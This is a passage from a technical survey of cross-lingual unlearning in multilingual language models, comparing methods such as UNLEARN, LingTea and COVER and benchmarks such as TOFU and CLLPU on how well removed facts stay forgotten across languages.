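In an experiment on Llama 2 70B without the second step, removing the ability to solve school word problems cut the model's score on them from 48% to 2%, but also cut its score on simple arithmetic from 99% to 63%. With the second step, the model scored 9% on word problems and 96% on arithmetic. When Lizzo and Heck tried to remove arithmetic and keep word problems, arithmetic fell only to 83%, apparently because solving word problems uses nearly everything that arithmetic does. A method that separates knowledge by its directions can't remove knowledge if all of its directions are shared with the knowledge being protected.

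In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck apply the same idea to languages by translating TOFU and training a set of matrices for each language. As a simplified example, suppose the facts have the direction $(4, 1, 0)$ in English and $(4, 0, 1)$ in Spanish. The shared part is $(4, 0, 0)$. Taking this as $u$ and the English direction as $v$ leaves $(0, 1, 0)$, the part found only in English.

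When the researchers subtracted the shared part from the weights, the model passed TOFU's test of forgetting in every language and kept most of its other abilities. To confine forgetting to one language, they subtracted only that language's remaining part. The model forgot the facts in that language and lost a modest amount of its other abilities there, but almost nothing changed in the other languages.

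This is the most direct evidence that removing a shared component can remove facts everywhere. A practical drawback is that finding the shared part requires the forget set in all the languages. It is also unclear why directions from a network that started with random weights should match the directions that store the same facts in the trained model, so the case for the method rests on its results.

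### How subspace removal compares with other methods

Lizzo and Heck also tested whether UNLEARN worked with the forget set in only one language. The table gives their results for Llama 3 after unlearning 20 authors in English. The forgetting score is the p-value from a test for differences between the unlearned model and a retain-only model, and a score above 0.1 counts as a pass. Utility combines nine measures of the abilities and knowledge the model should keep. FLAT is a method that uses only the forget set.

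| Method | Forgetting, tested in English | Utility in English | Forgetting, tested in Spanish | Utility in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.001 | 0.62 | Below 0.001 | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent | Below 0.001 | 0.00 | Below 0.001 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Below 0.001 | 0.59 | Below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.23 | Below 0.001 | 0.09 |
| FLAT | 0.08 | 0.61 | Below 0.001 | 0.42 |
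| UNLEARN | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

UNLEARN was the only method that passed in either language, and it also did best on two other multilingual models, Mixtral and Aya 23. But the other methods did surprisingly badly. Gradient difference barely affected Llama's utility in English but almost eliminated it in Spanish. In the study by Farashah and colleagues, the same method did less harm in French than in English to the answers a model should keep. The two studies used different models and settings, so part of UNLEARN's advantage may come from how the researchers set up the other methods.

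A pass also means only that the statistical test found no clear difference from the retain-only model. The two models may still differ, and individual facts may have survived.

UNLEARN was less successful when the script changed. After English unlearning, Llama 3 passed in Italian and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed in Hindi's usual Devanagari script. Its utility in Devanagari also fell by 31%. Aya 23 failed on Chinese characters but passed on the same Chinese text in the Latin alphabet. Unlearning in Devanagari made Llama 3 pass only in Devanagari.

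The newer Llama 4 lost less utility in Devanagari (21%) but still failed the forgetting test there after English unlearning. Subtracting the English directions therefore doesn't reliably remove everything the languages share.

Lizzo and Heck are more cautious in their follow-up paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*. They argue that passing a fixed test shows only that a model appears to forget under that test. They recommend testing with translations and reworded questions first, then deliberately trying to recover the information, a step they leave to future work. Until someone tries this on a model whose shared subspace has been removed, it remains unclear whether the model's broad forgetting is erasure or very effective suppression.

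### What happens when researchers edit a fact

Model editing also tests whether languages share one place where researchers can change a fact. Verma and colleagues made edits in English that often failed in Hindi, Chinese and Urdu, partly because each language needed a change in a different direction.

That problem persisted even when Verma and colleagues selected the layer separately for each fact. The English edit also gave little information about what change another language would need. Making the model's internal activity more similar across languages helped only partly and could affect the model's other abilities.

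*CLM-Bench* (2026) reports even stronger separation between Chinese and English. Researchers could edit a fact to have one new answer in Chinese and a different one in English, and the model would give each answer in the matching language. The two edits were nearly at right angles, so the edit for one language made almost none of the change needed for the other.

*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) concludes that edited knowledge can spread to other languages. The researchers tested edits with questions in languages they had not used for editing. In their example, they edit a model in English to say that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, then ask about his employer in Spanish.

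These results suggest caution in choosing which layers to edit by how similar their activity is across languages, because that similarity did not give researchers one place where they could rewrite a fact for every language. But rewriting a fact is harder than removing it, because an edit that makes a model answer "Batumi" in Russian has to produce that particular answer, while one that stops it answering "Kutaisi" may only need to disrupt the old answer. An English edit could therefore remove the old answer in Russian even if it failed to replace it with the new one. To find out, researchers would have to record whether the old answer disappeared as well as whether the new one appeared.

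### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Targeted unlearning is based on the assumption that changing the weights that store a fact removes it better than changing other weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) challenge this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They first tested three methods that try to locate stored facts. Each method selected 10% of the MLPs' value vectors, which are the lists of numbers that an MLP combines to produce its output. Unlearning with NPO worked slightly better on a random 10% of these vectors than on any of the three selections.

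That could be because the methods targeted the wrong part of the model. Lee and colleagues therefore created models in which they knew where the facts were stored. They trained a model on TOFU's retain set, chose 10% of its value vectors at random, and taught it the remaining facts by changing only those vectors. They then made it unlearn those facts in two ways, by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

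The table shows how well each version balanced forgetting against keeping other facts over the whole course of unlearning. Higher numbers are better. The first method is a variant of gradient ascent.

| Method | Llama 3.1, correct vectors | Llama 3.1, other vectors | OLMo 2, correct vectors | OLMo 2, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
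| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues also trained the MLPs directly to match the outputs of the retain-only model. Changing the other vectors worked about as well as changing the correct ones. The researchers conclude that unlearning does not depend on one fixed set of weights.

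This is a serious objection to claims that a method works because it finds where a fact is stored. It is less damaging to Li and colleagues' results on depth. Lee and colleagues took both sets of vectors from the entire model, so each set included many from the middle layers. Their experiment shows that the exact vectors may not matter, but it doesn't test whether changing only the last few layers can make a model unlearn.

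The experiment also leaves open whether both forms of unlearning last equally well. When Lee and colleagues changed the other vectors, the ones that stored the facts stayed unchanged. The model could still score well if the new changes cancelled the effect of those vectors, which would suppress the facts without removing them. Researchers have to test how easily the facts return to tell suppression from removal.

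Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, did this with personal details of invented people. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and 1,200 invented profiles. They divided the profiles into six groups and restricted training on each group to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Training on ordinary text could change all the weights. This let the researchers store the details to be forgotten and the details to be kept in different weights.

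They then measured whether unlearning changed the right weights. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that a method distinguished the right weights perfectly. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three existing methods, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, even though the model appeared to forget the addresses well. When the researchers restricted gradient difference to the right weights, it scored 0.915, and the model forgot the addresses slightly better with less damage to its general abilities.

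After further training on other people's details, some of the forgotten addresses returned, with the fewest returning in the models that had unlearned through the correct weights. This supports the idea that knowing where a fact is stored can make forgetting last, even if it makes little difference to an ordinary test. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO resisted recovery just as well.

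None of the three existing methods used gradient difference, so the benefit could come partly from the unlearning objective rather than the location. Running gradient difference on an equal number of weights outside that location would separate the two explanations. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of control with their methods.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found stark differences in how well unlearning and editing held up, depending on how they chose which parts of the model to change. They favour changing the layers that look up a fact over the later parts that extract the answer. One possible reason they offer is that if unlearning blocks only one way of extracting the answer, another could still work.

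These experiments make it more plausible that changing the shared middle stage works better than changing only the output, but they don't show that a developer has to find the exact weights that store a fact. Lee et al. and Boglioni et al. also controlled where their models stored facts, which ordinary training does not do. Neither team tested whether unlearning through the correct weights removes facts in other languages.

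Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may spread a memory across many weights. They suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights or modules from the start, so that a developer could concentrate unlearning there. But someone would have to recognize the sensitive documents during training. If the developer's filter missed a Russian page about Varamidze or a table listing her birthplace, that data would still change the ordinary weights.

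## Which languages must an unlearning request cover?

A developer who has to remove Keto Varamidze's birthplace from a multilingual model can supply forget examples in English only, in the language the fact came from, in a few chosen languages, or in every language the model supports. Each added language requires another translation of the forget set and can damage the model further. In the available experiments, unlearning in three well-chosen languages comes fairly close to unlearning in all of them. But choosing those languages well is difficult, and some answers leak even after unlearning in every language.

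### One language, three or all

Skow and colleagues compared these options on nine models, each trained on facts about TOFU's invented authors in six languages. They used SimNPO to remove what the models had learned about some of these authors, then graded the models' written answers in all six languages. The last column shows the drop in the probability of correct answers about authors that were meant to be kept.

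| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that disclosed the fact in full | Gibberish answers about forgotten authors | Loss on facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 12.9 points |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 10.5 points |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 13.0 points |

Unlearning in all six languages produced more than five times as much gibberish as unlearning in English, but most of that increase appeared with three languages. The researchers counted gibberish only in answers about the forgotten authors, so the figures don't show whether the models wrote worse on other subjects.

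Skow and colleagues also write that unlearning in all the languages does more harm to retained facts. It did more harm than unlearning in the best three, but almost the same amount as unlearning in English alone. The comparison also favors the best three because the researchers picked them after testing all 20 possible combinations.

In their results, averaged over every combination of languages and all nine models, the access left in the other languages fell from 82% after unlearning in one language to 59% with two and 36% with three. English was the best single language for eight of the nine models, but unlearning in English still left 64% to 77%.

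Unlearning a fact in the language it was learned in works well in that language, but the model can still recall some of it in English. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, unlearning German-taught facts in German lowered Qwen's English score only from 16 to 10. Unlearning them in English lowered the English score to 3 but left about half of the German score. Developers also rarely know which language a model learned a real fact in, and it may have learned the fact in several.

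A language with little training text is a poor choice on its own. After unlearning in Hindi's usual script, Llama 3 passed the forgetting test only in that script. But unlearning in several languages together can work even when unlearning in any one of them doesn't. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Llama 4 passed in Hindi's usual script after unlearning in all the other languages and scripts at once, but not after unlearning in any single one. These probably included Hindi in the Latin alphabet, which would make this an easier test than a completely new language.

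### LingTea: adjusting what the model retains

Choi and colleagues designed LingTea for unlearning in many languages at once. It picks a language at random for each training step, so it takes about as long as unlearning in one language. It alternates between gradient ascent on the forget set and a step that protects other knowledge by minimizing this loss:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \kappa\, L_{\text{copy}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{text}}$$

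$L_{\text{copy}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, and $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary training loss on a retained passage. The weight $\kappa$ is the average probability that the original model gave to the words in that passage. The model mainly learns to copy its original predictions if $\kappa$ is 0.7 for an English passage, but mainly learns from the text if $\kappa$ is 0.2 for a Swahili one, because its original Swahili predictions are less worth copying. The objective for forgetting is the same in every language.

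The table gives the percentage of facts that BLOOM, with 3 billion weights, answered correctly after unlearning 32 real facts in nine languages. The second column covers French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese, and the third covers Catalan, Hindi and Bengali.

| Method | Facts to forget, English | Facts to forget, five major languages | Facts to forget, three languages with less text | Other facts, English |
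|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 24.4 | 14.6 | 46.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 16.7 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 40.8 |
| LingTea, all languages together | 19.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 47.1 |
| LingTea, one language at a time | 17.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 46.1 |

LingTea removed the targeted facts about as well as gradient ascent and preserved more of the other facts. Its advantage in removal was clearer on XGLM with 2.9 billion weights, where it lowered the English score from 34.4% to 14.6%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 29.2%. These English scores are rough because they come from 32 facts and three runs. On five standard multilingual tests, models treated with LingTea did about as well as the originals.

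The last row of the table, which Choi and colleagues call the "Oracle", is LingTea applied to one language at a time, which takes longer as the number of languages grows. They did not train a model on only the data to be retained, so we can't tell from the scores how close LingTea came to complete forgetting. Combining languages did make unlearning less effective in Catalan, Hindi and Bengali, where BLOOM kept nearly three times as many of the unwanted facts as it did with separate unlearning.

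LingTea also needs the forget set in every language. Choi and colleagues found that forgetting became harder as they increased the number of passages up to fourfold, and they point out that using ten languages multiplies the number of examples by ten.

### COVER: choosing a few languages

Skow and colleagues developed COVER to choose a small set of languages before unlearning begins. It predicts how well forgetting will spread from the chosen languages to the rest, and needs only harmless questions translated into all the candidate languages. The developer then translates the forget set into the chosen languages.

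COVER first measures how closely the model connects each pair of languages. The researchers used two sets of 100 questions about authors the model should remember. For each question, they took the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt and calculated their cosine similarity to the hidden states for questions in another language, averaged over the layers. The margin from language $s$ to language $t$ is the average over all questions $i$ of:

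$$\text{sim}(i_s, i_t) - \max_{j \neq i}\, \text{sim}(i_s, j_t)$$

The first term is the similarity between a question and its translation, and the second is the similarity between that question and the closest unrelated question in the other language. If an English question has a similarity of 0.90 to its Russian translation and 0.70 to the closest unrelated Russian question, its margin is 0.20. The subtraction is necessary because unrelated questions often have very similar hidden states too.

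COVER then scores each possible set $S$. It gives every language outside the set, $t$, the largest margin from any language in the set, $M_{s \to t}$, and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage}(S) = \text{average over } t \notin S \text{ of } \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a developer can afford to unlearn in two of three languages, English, German and Russian. The following margins are invented.

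| From | To English | To German | To Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| German | 0.28 | – | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Russian | 0.18 | 0.12 | – | 0.15 |

Choosing English and German leaves out Russian, so that pair scores 0.20, the larger of 0.20 and 0.10. Choosing English and Russian leaves out German and scores 0.30, while German and Russian score 0.28, so COVER would choose English and Russian. English and German have the highest averages but make the worst pair, because neither is closely connected to Russian.

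The full method replaces this score with a learned ranking. For each set of languages, a linear formula combines six numbers, including the average coverage, the lowest coverage of any omitted language and how much coverage varies between languages. The researchers fitted the formula to 180 earlier results, one for each of the 20 three-language sets in each of the nine models, whereas the basic coverage score can be calculated without earlier results.

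### How much does COVER help?

Skow and colleagues tested COVER on two new groups of TOFU authors. COVER selected three languages from English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. The table shows the average access remaining in the three omitted languages.

| Model and request | Average of all 20 sets | COVER | Best set from an earlier request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, first | 39.2% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
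| Aya, second | 36.6% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Qwen, first | 49.9% | 43.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen, second | 47.1% | 40.9% | 42.7% |
| Llama, first | 48.7% | 44.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama, second | 49.9% | 42.4% | 42.4% |

COVER left 7.8% to 27.3% less access than an average choice of three languages. But more than a quarter of the original access remained in every case, and over 40% remained in Qwen and Llama. For Aya and Qwen, the learned ranking chose the same languages as the basic score. For Llama, reusing the set of languages that worked best on an earlier request did much better than COVER on one request and equally well on the other. A developer who handles many requests could therefore test the combinations thoroughly once and reuse the best one.

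The learned ranking was more useful on a collection of stories and biographies, where it left 32.1% of Qwen's access in the omitted languages, compared with 39.3% for the basic score and 40.8% for an average choice.

The gains were much smaller on 100 real news articles with human translations into eight languages. When the prompt started at the beginning of an article, COVER reduced the remaining access by 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen, again compared with an average choice. For prompts from the middle of an article, the reductions were 2.0% and 0.9%. The models, especially Aya, also became less accurate at reproducing the text they were supposed to retain. Part of the difference from TOFU may come from the task, since these tests measure how well a model continues an article rather than whether it can answer a question about a fact.

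After unlearning in the languages COVER chose, about a quarter of each model's written answers about TOFU authors still disclosed the full fact. With three comparison sets of languages, the average was 27% to 29%, depending on the model. These figures average over six languages, including the three used for unlearning, so the share was probably higher in the omitted languages. In a separate experiment, Qwen was trained more gently to unlearn the facts in the same three languages COVER had chosen for it. Afterward, 34% of its answers disclosed the full fact overall, and 41% did in the omitted languages.

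Skow and colleagues also tried giving some of the chosen languages more weight during unlearning. Calculated weights reduced Qwen's full disclosures from 34% to 30%. Swapping the Arabic and Japanese weights still reduced them to 31%, so the improvement may have little to do with the calculation.

### Why the three best languages may not be the best three

Skow and colleagues found that testing each language separately and combining the three that work best is an unreliable way to choose a set. In one set of runs with English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, Japanese was the worst single language for all three model families, yet it was in the best set of three for each of them. Qwen's best single languages were English, Spanish and Chinese, but together they were its worst set, leaving 55% of access in the omitted languages, compared with 26% for Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

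One reason, suggested by the invented margins above, is that strong languages may cover the same neighbours and leave the same gaps. A language that is rarely affected by unlearning in other languages may also need its own forget examples, even if unlearning in it has little effect on the others. Japanese may be such a language. Part of the apparent benefit of including it comes from the scoring, because the average covers only the omitted languages and so no longer counts Japanese.

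It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the results for written answers were mixed. Qwen disclosed the full fact in 25.2% of answers with either its three best single languages or COVER's choice. For Llama, COVER's choice reduced full disclosures from 32.4% to 25.7%.

The ranking of sets is also less stable for some groups of languages. When the order of the training examples changed, the rankings for six Latin-alphabet languages correlated at only 0.20 to 0.45, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the group with Hausa and Nepali. The Latin-alphabet sets also differed less in how much access they left, so the choice of set matters less for those languages.

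### When a request covers only one language

A developer might want a model to withhold a topic in only one language, for legal or cultural reasons, and still discuss it in others. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced CLLPU, a benchmark that tests both unlearning requests that cover every language and those that cover only one.

CLLPU uses 80 pairs of similar topics from Wikipedia, such as Hurricanes Helene and Milton, and the model has to forget one topic in each pair and keep the other. The benchmark contains 800 pairs of matching facts, 500 for requests that cover every language and 300 for requests that cover only one. Translations and rewordings bring the total to 72,000 questions in ten languages. All the topics date from after the release of Llama 3.1, the model used in the experiments, so its training data probably didn't include them.

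Shao and colleagues taught Llama the facts in all ten languages, then unlearned them in one language at a time with six methods. The table gives the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, averaged over the ten languages used for unlearning. Ideally, only the scores in the first results column would fall.

| Method | Facts to forget, unlearning language | Facts to forget, other languages | Similar facts to keep, unlearning language | Similar facts to keep, other languages |
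|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gradient difference | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

None of the methods confined forgetting to one language. NPO and SimNPO protected similar facts in the language used for unlearning but not in the others. After NPO in Arabic, the score for similar facts was 0.60 in Arabic and averaged 0.03 in the other nine languages. The retain set was also in Arabic, so training did not directly protect those facts in the other languages. Adding retain examples in those languages might help, even when the forget set is in only one language.

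A general test can miss this damage. After gradient ascent, Llama had lost most of the similar facts but still scored 79% on a multilingual reading test, compared with 81% before.

For requests that covered every language, all six methods went further on average than retraining would have, even in languages other than the one used for unlearning. In those other languages, each method averaged 0.16 or less on the facts to forget, compared with 0.21 for a model trained only on the data to be kept. Shao and colleagues describe the forgetting as incomplete because it was weaker there than in the language used for unlearning. Some facts could still survive in particular pairs of languages. With gradient difference, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.52 in English, while unlearning in English left only 0.01 in Bengali.

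These results seem to contradict those of Skow and colleagues, whose models could still access most of the facts in other languages after unlearning in one. The main reason is probably that Shao and colleagues took the unlearning further. Skow and colleagues stopped just before the model matched a retain-only model in the language used for unlearning, while Shao and colleagues went well past that point. Some of the wider forgetting in the Shao experiment is therefore general damage, as the losses on similar facts suggest.

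Retraining provides no clear standard for a request that covers only one language. A model retrained without the German documents but with the French ones might still learn the facts from French and state them in German. Shao and colleagues therefore treat these requests as a test of control over the model's behaviour, and do not claim that success would mean the knowledge was gone.

The subspace method in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* confined forgetting to one language, but no one appears to have tested it on CLLPU's pairs of similar facts.
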